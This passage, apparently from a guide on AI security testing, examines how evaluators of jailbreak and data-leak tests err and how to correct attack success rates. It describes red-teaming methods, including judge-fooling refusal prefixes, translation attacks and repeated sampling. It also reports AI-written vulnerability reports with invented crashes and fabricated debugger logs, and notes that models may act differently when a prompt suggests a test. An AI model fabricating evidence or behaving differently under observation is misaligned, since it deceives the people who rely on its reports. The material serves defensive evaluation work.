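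The perfect score on divergence is also weaker evidence than it looks. The percentages in that row are consistent with 108 answers, or 36 for each target. If none of those answers contained training data, a judge that always answered "no leak" would score 100%. Grok's agreement with GPT-5.2 shows that both could recognize harmless text, but it doesn't show that either would detect an obscure web page reproduced by a target.

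GPT-5.2 or a person can judge whether an answer looks like a recited document, but that label can't establish whether the text was in the training data, because neither has access to the target's training set. A match with a known source is better evidence, provided the target could not have guessed the text.

Leak replay is at least designed to rule out guessing. Its hidden-name format comes from *Speak, Memory* (2023), a study of which books ChatGPT and GPT-4 had memorized. The study used passages of 40 to 60 tokens that contained no other names, so that the missing name should be nearly impossible to work out from context. According to AVID, Kimi K2 supplied the right name for 180 of 256 literary passages. That is far too many for blind guessing, but measuring the guessing rate would require matched controls, such as passages from novels published after the model was trained.

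A correct name doesn't show that the novel itself was in the training data, though. Garak's prompt uses the line "Stay gold, Ponyboy, stay gold" as an example, and a model could have learned that line from web pages that quote it. As with the *Harry Potter* extraction, an ASR of 70% on this test is also almost no evidence about leakage of private records, because published books have far more copies online.

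### How judges go wrong

Other studies in 2026 compared LLM judges with human labels, mostly on attacks that try to get harmful advice from a model. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, used 596 answers, each labeled by three people. The study tested the HarmBench benchmark's classifier, which was trained for this task, and three small general models acting as judges. The last column of the table is calculated from the published precision and recall and the share of answers that people considered harmful, about 45%.

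| Evaluator | Precision | Recall | ASR it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

Qwen2.5-7B produced a badly wrong score despite its high precision. Nearly all the answers it flagged were harmful, but it missed more than four out of five harmful answers.

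Gao then added the sentence "I'm sorry, but I cannot help with that request" in front of harmful answers that the judges had caught, and left the rest unchanged. This reversed 39% to 88% of the verdicts, depending on the judge. The trained classifier almost never changed its verdict, but it failed on 21 of 30 answers when Gao used its weights to compute a misleading string to add at the end. For leak testing, the refusal sentence is the more practical concern because real answers can take that form, as in the salary example that opens with "I can't". The judges were much smaller than Grok 4.1 or GPT-4o, and Gao did not tune their instructions, so larger judges may do considerably better.

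*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found the opposite error, too many hits. The researchers attacked four models and collected 6,642 answers that an automatic judge flagged as harmful. People agreed with the judge on only 1,437 (22%). On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four other judges did only slightly better than chance on average. That result overstates how badly judges do on a complete scan, because the researchers left out every answer that the first judge passed, including plain refusals, which are the easiest to classify. Still, 78% of the flagged answers were false alarms, which is a serious problem for anyone who reads a list of hits.

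The study also found that some attacks appear more successful because judges make mistakes. One method tries up to 10,000 variations of a prompt and keeps the answer that a judge rates most harmful. Among so many answers, the judge is likely to rate a few harmless ones as harmful. Garak's hit@k measure, the share of prompts that succeed at least once in k attempts, has a milder version of this problem. The measure is reasonable because an attacker can keep trying and needs only one success. But if an evaluator wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers and its errors are independent, a target that never gives a harmful answer will have a hit@5 of about 23%.

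Evaluators disagree partly because they define success differently. *JailMeter* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if the model understands the malicious request and answers it completely. By that standard, one trained classifier judged 80.3% of answers correctly, but only 53.5% of the answers it marked as successful attacks were. The annotators for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted any answer in which the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would not work. That definition may be sensible for testing a model's willingness to help with a crime, but in a leak test it would count an invented salary as a leak.

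*Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (October 2026) concludes that a reported attack success rate can depend more on the evaluator than on the attack. It proposes replacing the single verdict with a series of simpler tasks that use decoy prompts. This method reduces false positives but misses some attacks. The paper tests it only with judge models of 8 to 12 billion parameters.

### Replacing only the weak evaluators

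A judge has to process every prompt and answer, which adds to the cost of a scan. Erez and colleagues estimated how much accuracy the extra spending adds by replacing Garak's evaluators with Grok one at a time, starting with the one whose replacement improved accuracy most. The scan itself cost $14.86.

| Evaluators replaced | Accuracy | Added cost per scan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | None |
| The few with the most to gain | 81.9% | $0.15 |
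| Those and the next group | 88.6% | $1.66 |
| All | 89.3% | $5.25 |

Accuracy peaked at 89.9% with 17 evaluators replaced, then fell slightly as Grok took over categories where the fixed rules were better. The drop is too small to matter much, especially since the researchers chose the order of replacement using the same answers they used to measure accuracy. The savings are a more convincing reason to keep some of the fixed rules. "Latent injection", a category with very long prompts, accounted for 47% of the text Grok had to read, or roughly $2.50 of the added cost, and its accuracy rose by only two points.

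For the training-data tests, a tester could sensibly keep the fixed rule for leak replay and use a judge for divergence. The tester would then need to search for the source of anything the judge marks as a possible leak. A tester with little time could also read only the answers on which a rule and a judge disagree. This would catch the polite refusal in the salary example but not the invented figure, which both evaluators counted as a hit.

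Garak has added a refusal classifier since the version that Erez and colleagues tested. The classifier was trained on about 19,900 synthetic examples and should depend less on exact phrases. Garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* describes how its developers measure the precision and recall of the built-in evaluators. Some of the labels for those measurements come from language models, so they raise the same question as GPT-5.2's labels.

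Its reports also give a confidence interval for each ASR, calculated by repeatedly resampling the recorded results. Unless an evaluator's error rates are available, the calculation assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes. Under the "no refusal" rule, all 36 of Kimi K2's answers to the repeat test were hits, so every resample would contain only hits and the interval would run from 100% to 100%.

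## False alarms from code scanners and AI-written vulnerability reports

Attack scanners test a running application from outside, while code scanners read its source code without running it and report lines that may contain a flaw. Code scanning, also called static application security testing (SAST), can find a leak before release and locate it in the code. But a reported line may be a false alarm, because it may never run with hostile input.

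### Patterns and data flows

The simplest code scanners search for risky patterns, such as a database command built from pieces of text. Others follow data through the program. *Sifting the Noise* (2026) describes how tools such as CodeQL turn the code into a database and search it for paths from a source, where outside data enters, to a sink, an operation that hostile data can make dangerous. Typical sinks are database queries, shell commands and file paths.

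Suppose the HR chatbot uses this code to look up how much leave an employee has left:

```python
TABLES = {"annual": "annual_leave", "sick": "sick_leave"}

def days_left(kind, employee_id):    # the model supplies both values
    table = TABLES[kind]             # any other kind raises an error
    return db.execute(f"SELECT days FROM {table} WHERE id = ?", [employee_id])

# In a separate test file:
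PAYROLL_KEY = "Kd82mPq0VzT5nYcB"     # opens only a fake payroll service
```

A data-flow scanner may falsely report an SQL injection, a flaw that lets an outsider change a database command, because the user's message influences `kind` and `kind` determines part of the command. But the lookup accepts only two values and replaces each with a fixed table name, so nothing a user types can get into the command. A search for secrets may also falsely flag the key, which is useless outside the tests.

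The code does contain a real leak. Nothing checks that `employee_id` belongs to the person asking, so an employee could use the chatbot to look up a colleague's sick leave. The scanner would probably miss this because the query itself is safely written and the scanner has no information about the company's access rules.

Developers of code scanners deliberately accept many false alarms. According to *QASecClaw* (2026), most of these tools report a suspicious pattern rather than risk missing a real vulnerability. *Sifting the Noise* also points to a trade-off between precision and the ability to handle large programs.

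### Fifteen scanners on the same code

*RealVuln* (Pellew and Raza, 2026) compared three rule-based scanners, ten general language models and two specialized AI scanners on the same 26 Python applications, which other developers had deliberately made vulnerable for teaching and hacking contests. The language models could open files, search the code and run commands.

Pellew and Raza labeled 676 vulnerabilities by hand, along with 120 traps, pieces of code that look dangerous but are safe. In one trap, a login function passes the user's input to a database library that automatically keeps it separate from the command. A finding counted as correct if it named the right file, an acceptable type of flaw and a line within ten lines of the labeled code. All others counted as false positives.

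| Kind | Scanner | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | Semgrep | 0.205 | 0.175 |
| Rule-based | Snyk | 0.282 | 0.167 |
| Rule-based | SonarQube | 0.611 | 0.065 |
| General model | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.785 | 0.498 |
| General model | Grok 4.20 Reasoning | 0.927 | 0.263 |
| General model | The other eight | 0.618–0.837 | 0.197–0.491 |
| Specialized | Kolega.Dev | 0.388 | 0.809 |
| Specialized | SecLab Taskflow Agent | 0.605 | 0.077 |

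The general models had higher precision than the rule-based tools and found more of the flaws. The gap was widest where a scanner has to work out what the code does. For SQL injection, recall was 95% for the general models and 32% for the rule-based tools.

The choice between Kolega.Dev and Sonnet is less clear. The published rates imply that Kolega.Dev found about 550 vulnerabilities and raised 860 false alarms, while Sonnet found about 340 and raised 90. Pellew and Raza rank the scanners by a score that gives recall nine times the weight of precision, which puts Kolega.Dev first. With equal weights, Sonnet is first and Kolega.Dev sixth. Pellew and Raza disclose that they work for the company that makes Kolega.Dev, and they have published their labels and raw results so that others can check them.

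Kolega.Dev's precision may be higher than the table shows. At most 120 of its 860 false alarms can be traps. The rest matched nothing on the list, so they could include real flaws that the labelers missed or repeat reports of the same flaw.

Language models may also have an unfair advantage, because the applications are public and were probably in their training data. Pellew and Raza argue that the traps reduce this problem, since information that a file is vulnerable doesn't help a model recognize the safe code in it. But a model that has memorized a published walkthrough of an application could use it to distinguish the real flaws from the traps.

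Precision is probably lower on ordinary software, where flaws are rarer. The 26 applications contain about 20,000 lines of code in total, with one labeled vulnerability for every 30 lines.

### Earlier counts of noise

Other studies have found even lower precision for rule-based scanners. Pellew and Raza cite a report by the security company Ghost Security, which classified 91% of 2,166 findings as noise. For command injection flaws in Python applications built with the Flask framework, the report gives a "false positive rate" of 99.5%, meaning the share of findings that were false, so precision was 0.5%.

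The 99.5% figure covers one type of flaw in one framework, so it doesn't describe scanners in general. Both figures also depend on what Ghost Security counted as noise, and neither measures how many real flaws the scanner missed.

Independent evaluations have had similar, though less dramatic, results. In two rounds of tests by the US standards agency NIST, also cited by Pellew and Raza, 8–30% of warnings were relevant to security, depending on the tool and the programming language. *Memoir* (2026) reports that CodeQL raised 865 alerts on 120 Java projects and that manual checks found 95.66% of the alerts were false, leaving fewer than 40 real ones.

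### What language models change

Language models can remove many of these false alarms because they can interpret the surrounding code. A model could recognize that `TABLES` limits the possible values, or infer from a file's name and comments that a key is for testing. *ZeroFalse* (2025) uses a model to decide whether each alert from a conventional scanner is real. The model receives the alert, the path the data takes, and information about that type of flaw. The best models reached an F1 score of 0.912 on a set of short, artificial Java programs and 0.955 on another set of Java tests. The artificial programs are easier to judge than a large application with checks spread over many files.

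A conventional scanner at least points to code that exists, but a model can also invent a flaw, including the code and the evidence. Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of curl, a widely used data transfer program, received many reports of invented flaws in 2025. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) describes one in which the vulnerable function did not exist, the crash did not happen, and the reporter's record of a debugging session was made up, including the contents of the processor's registers. A maintainer can't dismiss such a report on its wording, because it contains the kind of detail that a real one would.

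### What maintainers received

Stenberg tried several ways to stop the invented reports, according to the news site LWN. A form asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. Banned reporters could open new accounts. On February 1, 2026, curl ended its bug bounty, which paid people for finding vulnerabilities.

AI-assisted reports had already produced good results in 2025, when the researcher Joshua Rogers sent curl a long list of possible problems found with AI tools. Willison, in *Daniel Stenberg's note on AI assisted curl bug reports*, quotes Stenberg calling them "truly awesome findings" and counts 49 code changes completed as a result. Most of the problems were small bugs.

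By spring 2026, made-up vulnerability reports to curl had become rare. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg wrote that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and that almost all involved AI. About 15–16% described confirmed vulnerabilities, a share at least as high as before the surge in reports. Maintainers of many other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they saw the same trend. Better models probably explain much of the change. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20% of the vulnerabilities in CyberGym, an academic benchmark, in early 2025 and over 85% in 2026.

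Google, by contrast, stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through the bounty program for its open-source software on October 1, 2026. It said that automated submissions had risen sharply and that the "vast majority" were not valid (quoted in Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). One possible reason for the difference is that Google was still offering rewards, which attract people who submit a model's output without checking it. Google didn't say how many of the invalid reports were made up and how many described real bugs that posed no security risk.

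That distinction accounts for most of the errors in recent reports to curl. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (May 2026), Stenberg describes a report produced with Anthropic's model Mythos that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Curl's security team spent several hours on them and accepted one. Another was an ordinary bug, and the other three were false positives about behavior already covered in curl's documentation.

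A larger batch arrived on November 5 from OSS Scanner, a service that searches open-source projects with Anthropic's models. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) explains that enrolled projects receive reports no human has reviewed. The email to curl listed 45 vulnerabilities. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* says the maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs. The last report was completely wrong, because it recommended replacing correct code with code that would have introduced the flaw it warned about.

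The precision of this batch is therefore 11% if only vulnerabilities count, and 91% if any real bug counts. Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but called far too many bugs vulnerabilities. The curl project had recently raised its standard for a low-severity vulnerability, so it might have accepted more of the 45 reports as vulnerabilities a year earlier.

### Proof by reproduction

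The best way to catch an invented flaw is to try to reproduce it with a test in a safe copy of the software. For the missing permission check in the HR chatbot, a tester could run an adapted version of the two-account canary test on an isolated machine with no connection to the real payroll. The tester gives a fictional employee B an unusual balance, such as 17.25 days of sick leave, and asks for it as employee A. If the answer contains that number, the tester adds the missing check and repeats the test. The number should no longer appear.

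Reproducing a reported vulnerability rules out most of the errors described so far. A tester can't run an invented function or trigger an invented crash. If the tester tries the supposed SQL injection, the lookup will reject every hostile value.

The test has to start from something an attacker can control. A test can fairly call `days_left` directly with hostile values, because a user may eventually persuade the model to supply them. But a test that skips the function and sends a hostile table name straight to the database proves nothing even if it succeeds, because no user can do that. Stenberg complains of a similar problem in AI-written reports, which often combine curl's options in sequences that no real application is likely to use.

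Reproducing a bug also can't establish that it matters for security. The 45 reports from OSS Scanner came with reproducers, and the curl team still decided that 40 of them were not vulnerabilities. To judge whether a bug is a vulnerability, someone has to know what the software is meant to guarantee and what an attacker would gain.

This helps explain why the reported precision of another Anthropic program is much higher. As of November 2, Anthropic's public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) listed 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities found by its models. Outside security firms had tried to reproduce 6,376 of them and judged 94.2% of those valid. That figure includes duplicates of known bugs and real bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because attackers can't normally reach the code. The 11% figure for curl came from its maintainers rather than from outside firms.

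The 94.2% also can't be applied to the remaining 31,590 candidates. The program prioritizes the most serious findings, so the reviewed ones are not a random sample, and Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or hypothesis the model produced before review. Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact. That number was 629, but it lags because patches take a long time to write.

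Failing to reproduce a reported vulnerability is weak evidence that the code is safe. One of the worst curl vulnerabilities in years, which OSS Scanner also found, could be fully exploited only under narrow conditions. As Stenberg explains in *A UAF turned RCE*, curl could keep using a piece of memory after releasing it, and a malicious server could exploit this to run its own code on the user's computer. The user had to be uploading about 135 kilobytes to that server, and the computer's memory had to be arranged in a particular way, which varies between versions of Linux and of the software libraries that curl uses. Under most other conditions, an attempted attack would at worst crash the program. The reporter included a complete software environment in which the attack worked, so the maintainers didn't have to recreate these conditions.

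A safe copy can differ from the live application in other ways that hide a real flaw, such as stricter permissions, fewer users or no shared cache. A leak that depends on two people asking at the same moment may not appear in a test with one person. If testers can't reproduce a finding, they should record the versions, settings and number of attempts, and treat the finding as unconfirmed unless the code shows why the attack can't work.

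## What errors do to a security assessment

Readers of a security assessment often rely on a single number, such as an attack success rate (ASR) of 30%, to approve a release or choose a vendor. That number reflects both real failures and the evaluator's mistakes. A tester who knows how often the evaluator is wrong can estimate the true rate.

### Correcting a headline rate

The estimate needs two figures. Sensitivity, another name for recall, is the share of successful attacks that the evaluator flags. Specificity is the share of failed attacks that it correctly passes, or one minus the false positive rate. Together they determine the reported rate:

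reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

The first part comes from real successes and the second from false alarms. Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction to a 1978 paper by Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who used it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

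Suppose a scanner reports an attack success rate of 30%, and its evaluator has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. The true rate is then 0.10 / 0.70, or about 14%. In 1,000 attempts, about 143 attacks would succeed, and the evaluator would flag about 129 of them. It would also flag about 171 of the 857 failed attempts, so more than half of its 300 hits would be false.

With this evaluator, a system that never failed would have a measured failure rate of 20%, and one that failed every time would have a measured rate of 90%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that imperfect judges overstate low rates and understate high ones. In this example, the change from overstating to understating comes at a true failure rate of 67%, so a test will almost always make a reasonably secure system look worse than it is.

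The tester has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from answers that people have labeled, which adds uncertainty. If people labeled 100 successful and 100 failed attacks, Lee and colleagues' formula would give a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 24% for the true rate. If the error rates were known exactly, the interval would be about 10% to 18%. Most of the extra width comes from the specificity estimate, so further labels would be most useful on failed attacks. Lee and colleagues suggest labeling a small pilot sample first, such as ten answers of each kind, and using it to decide how to divide the remaining labels between the two kinds.

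The formula can also give an impossible answer, such as a true rate of −7% if the reported rate in this example were 15%. Lee and colleagues set such values to zero, but the tester should also check whether the evaluator produces false alarms less often on this system than it did on the labeled answers.

### When the correction fails

The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J and measures how good the evaluator is. It is 1 for a perfect evaluator and 0 for one that guesses. Dividing by a small J magnifies other errors. For example, with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 50%, J is 0.1, so an error of one percentage point in the reported rate changes the corrected rate by ten points.

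Comparisons between systems are riskier, because the same evaluator can make different errors on each. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which attacks succeed exactly half the time against both systems. The judge is 80% accurate on each, but it reports success rates of 46% for system A and 60% for system B. These figures imply that its sensitivity is 76% on A and 90% on B, and its specificity is 84% on A and 70% on B. A tester who measured the judge's errors only on A and used them to correct both results would get the correct rate of 50% for A, but 73% for B. This would widen the false gap between the systems from 14 points to 23.

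Some evaluators make errors more often on one model than on others. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a report that two judges often mistook one kind of safe answer from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely made this mistake with other models.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found an extreme case on real data. The task was grading answers to exam questions, but the arithmetic is the same for attacks. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with the same error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval of 19 to 49 points, so a reader would have concluded with great confidence that the better model was much worse.

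Measuring the judge's errors separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the new interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Another method, PPI++, did better. It starts from the average of the human labels for each model and refines it with the judge's verdicts on the remaining answers, relying on them less when the judge is poor. It correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated the gap at 14.9 points, about three times its true size. The judge's J for Gemma's biology answers was only 0.09, and when J is that low, Fiedler advises weakening the claim instead of looking for the method with the most favorable result.

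A comparison can still be unfair when the judge's measured error rates are similar for both models. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost tied and the difference in J was small enough to be chance, but the shared correction still put Gemma clearly behind.

Error rates can also vary with the type of attack. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, then translated the models' answers back. A keyword rule counted 96.0% of these attacks as successful, while a Qwen3 judge counted 2.7%. The researchers read 50 of one model's final answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The rule counted these as successful attacks because they contained no refusal. A specificity measured on ordinary English answers would be far too high for translation attacks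 like these.

### What a clean result allows

A test that finds no leaks only puts an upper limit on the leak rate. Suppose a tester makes 300 independent attempts and finds no leaks. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of that result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The test therefore rules out rates above 1% with 95% confidence, but not rates slightly below 1%. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit is three divided by the number of attempts.

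A leak rate of 1% per try is serious if an attacker can keep trying. The chance of at least one leak in 100 independent tries is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, and a simple script can send 100 prompts in minutes.

The 1% limit also assumes that the evaluator catches every leak. If it catches only 60% of them, the limit rises to about 1.7%. If the 300 tries are 30 prompts sent ten times each, and success depends entirely on the prompt, the tester has only 30 independent results and the limit is almost 10%.

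Testers still need to repeat each prompt, because random sampling means a prompt that fails once can succeed later. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B without any trick. On the first try, none of their three evaluators counted a success. When they sent each request 100 times, the keyword rule counted at least one success for every request, and the Qwen3 judge did so for half.

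Those figures don't show how often the model actually complied. If a judge wrongly flagged 0.7% of harmless answers, and its errors were independent, then with 100 answers per request it would produce at least one false hit for about half of the requests, even if the model never complied. Some of the answers were also incoherent or unrelated to the request. A tester who uses repeated tries should therefore have a person read the hits.

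A good average on single tries doesn't predict how a system will do under repeated tries. Chouldechova and colleagues varied the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less probable words. The success rate on one try stayed at about 20%, except at the highest temperatures. But the chance of at least one success in 49 tries rose with temperature, because more of the prompts that almost never worked at lower temperatures worked occasionally at higher ones.

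According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), model outputs vary even at temperature zero, for instance because of how a provider groups requests for processing. Providers can also serve the same model with different numerical precision or a shorter context, and may change these settings later. A clean result therefore applies only to the version, provider and dates tested. According to the guide, a model may also behave differently when something in the prompt suggests a test, so the same version could behave worse with real users.

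### Choosing between misses and false alarms

An evaluator who lowers the threshold for reporting a leak catches more leaks but raises more false alarms. Researchers who study extraction usually set the threshold high. The conformal test, for example, limits false claims but misses some memorized text.

Researchers have good reasons to risk missing memorized passages in order to avoid false claims. One well-supported passage is enough to prove that a model memorized something, even if the study misses a hundred others. A false claim can mislead a court, and it gives the accused company grounds to doubt the rest of the study. A later study with a better method can also find what an earlier one missed, as long as the model remains available. However, readers may take a low count as evidence that a model has memorized little.

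Security teams usually prefer false alarms to misses, because an attacker needs only one weakness, and it may well be the one the test missed. The team can review a false alarm and close it, while a missed leak may continue for months. But this reasoning fails once there are more alarms than the team has time to review, because additional false alarms then cause it to miss real leaks.

The right threshold also depends on what follows an alarm. If reviewing an alarm costs €50 in analyst time and a missed leak costs €20,000 on average, a review is worthwhile when the alarm has more than a 0.25% chance of being real. The detector from the first worked example has a precision of about 9%, so its alarms are well worth reviewing. But if acting on a false alarm would do as much harm as missing a real leak, as a public accusation or a canceled launch might, the team should act only when the alarm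 is more likely to be real than not. A company can therefore sensibly use a low threshold for starting an investigation and a much higher one for announcing its result.

### What false alarms cost

The most visible effect of false positives is the time spent checking them. In the 30% example, checking the 171 false hits at ten minutes each would take more than 28 hours. The curl team spent several hours checking the five findings in the Mythos report.

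False positives also make people stop responding, as Axelsson predicted for intrusion alarms. Curl decided to end its bug bounty and Google decided to stop accepting some reports, so people with real findings also lose a reward or a way to report them.

False alarms can block a release that should go ahead. Suppose a company refuses to release any application with an ASR above 15%. With the evaluator from the worked example, a perfect application would score about 20% and fail. The developers might then spend weeks fixing harmless answers, or reword refusals so that the evaluator stops flagging them, which would lower the ASR without making anyone safer.

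Wrong rankings are better documented. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that repeatedly rewrites a request. It succeeded on 100% of requests against Qwen3 8B and 98% against Vicuna 7B by the keyword rule, but on 4% and 64% by the Qwen3 judge's count. A buyer who saw only the keyword results would see little difference between the models. The judge could be biased because it belongs to the same model family as one of the targets. The scanner results of Erez and colleagues also depend on the evaluator.

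The number of tries can also reverse a ranking. Against Vicuna, the rewriting attack beat another method, DeepInception, by 32 points when rewriting got five searches and DeepInception got one answer per request. When rewriting got one search and DeepInception got five answers per request, rewriting trailed by 50 points. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison in which the winning attack scored 89% and the losing one 31%, but the winner had 392 chances per request and the loser had one.

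Companies may also send needless breach notices, because data protection laws such as the EU's GDPR give them little time to report many kinds of breach and they may have to decide before they finish investigating. A mistaken notice worries customers and may lead them to replace passwords and keys unnecessarily. The harm is sometimes small, as when OpenRouter warned users about MiniMax and asked them only to change their keys.

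Dismissing a true finding can do much more harm. The thefts in the Dragos study might have continued if the providers had ignored the warning, and a leak of medical details can't be reversed. Even a noisy source may deserve attention. If the curl team had learned to ignore OSS Scanner, it would not have fixed one of the project's worst flaws in years.

### One suspected leak, from alarm to verdict

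Suppose Tom, who works in sales, asks the HR chatbot who can sign a contract in April. The chatbot replies that Marta is away until April 24, recovering from back surgery, and a filter flags the answer.

The assessor first saves the question and answer, the full context, the retrieved passages, the tool calls, Tom's permissions at the time, the model version and the filter's verdict. Permissions and documents can change within hours, and some logs expire. The saved copy contains Marta's health data, so only the people working on the case should be able to open it. If other users could trigger the same leak, the company can immediately turn off the search over staff documents and continue testing on a copy of the system.

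Next, the assessor asks the same question 20 times in new sessions, from a test account with Tom's permissions. The surgery appears in six answers. If it had appeared in none, the assessor still could not have ruled out a leak, because 20 clean tries are consistent with a leak rate of up to 14%.

The assessor then runs a control to check whether the chatbot might be guessing. She asks 20 times about an invented colleague, and 20 times about Marta with the document search turned off. No answer mentions an operation. If the chatbot had also mentioned an operation for the invented colleague, its answer about Marta could have been a coincidence.

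The assessor checks whether the detail is real by sending the date and reason to the person who keeps the absence records and asking only whether they match. That person confirms that they do. If Marta had been on a training course instead, the surgery would have been made up and no record would have leaked.

The retrieval log shows two passages about Marta, an entry in the sales team's calendar that gives the date of return and a note in the personnel file that mentions the surgery. The assessor removes the note from the test copy and asks the question another 20 times. The answers still give the date but no longer mention the surgery. If the note were not the source and each answer still had a 30% chance of mentioning the surgery, all 20 answers would omit it in fewer than 1 in 1,000 such tests.

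Everyone in sales may read the calendar, so Tom was entitled to the date. Only HR staff and Marta's manager may open the personnel file, and Tom is neither. One detail is therefore a confirmed leak, caused by a search that ignores the file's permissions.

The assessor rates the harm only after that. One colleague has learned a health detail, which can't be undone. Other people may be affected, so the assessor searches the old retrieval logs for passages that the user had no right to see and checks which of them appeared in an answer. The result determines how many people the company has to inform and whether it must notify a regulator. The report should rate severity separately from certainty, because the severity of a leak doesn't depend on how well it has been proven.

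A case with missing logs may never be resolved. If the company had kept no record of the retrieved passages and the surgery never appeared again, the right verdict would be "unconfirmed". Calling the finding a false positive would require positive evidence, such as an absence record that contradicts the answer.

Short guides for companies cover similar topics. For example, *Public AI App Data Exposure* (Jungco, 2026) lists verifying the exposure, preserving evidence, containing the risk and assessing notification duties. Official guidance on incidents is less developed. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) is a November notice about incidents involving what the agency calls "super intelligence". It lists evidence collection and an update of NIST's general incident-response guidelines as future work.

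### What a report should state

A report needs to include the error rates so that readers can use the correction formula, and the number of tries so that they can judge a clean result. The table shows what a report on the 30% example might contain.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Definition of success | The answer gives a real, restricted fact to a user who may not see it |
| Evaluator | Name and version of the judge model, with its full instructions |
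| Error rates | Sensitivity 90% and specificity 80%, from 100 successful and 100 failed attacks on this system, labeled by people |
| Number of tries | 1,000 different prompts, one answer each |
| Result | 30% reported, 14% corrected, 95% interval from 2% to 24% |
| System tested | Model version, provider, temperature, active safeguards and test dates |
| Manual review | 50 of the 300 hits, chosen at random, of which 21 were real |

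If the tester sends each prompt several times, the report should also state whether one success is enough to count the prompt as successful. A report that compares systems should give separate error rates for each system. Chouldechova and colleagues also recommend breaking these rates down by attack method, and Fiedler asks for a confidence interval on the difference in J between the systems.

Much of this matches official guidance, but that guidance applies to a different kind of test. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute presented *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* as the first guide from the International Network, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. In it, the Network tells evaluators to check LLM judges against human labels on a representative sample, run several trials per item and report uncertainty. It also asks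 them to keep complete logs of both the tested model and the judge, and to record the model version, provider and settings. The guide mainly covers tests of what models can do, and explicitly excludes red-team testing and the interpretation of results.

The US draft that it builds on, NIST AI 800-2, has a similar scope. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which opened the draft for comment in January 2026, describes voluntary practices for choosing and running benchmarks and reporting the results. Security testers can adopt most of these practices unchanged, but neither document sets an acceptable false positive rate for a leak test or the number of tries without a leak that is enough to pass. The tester and the customer have to agree on both figures before the test begins, because afterwards each will be tempted to choose figures that suit the result.
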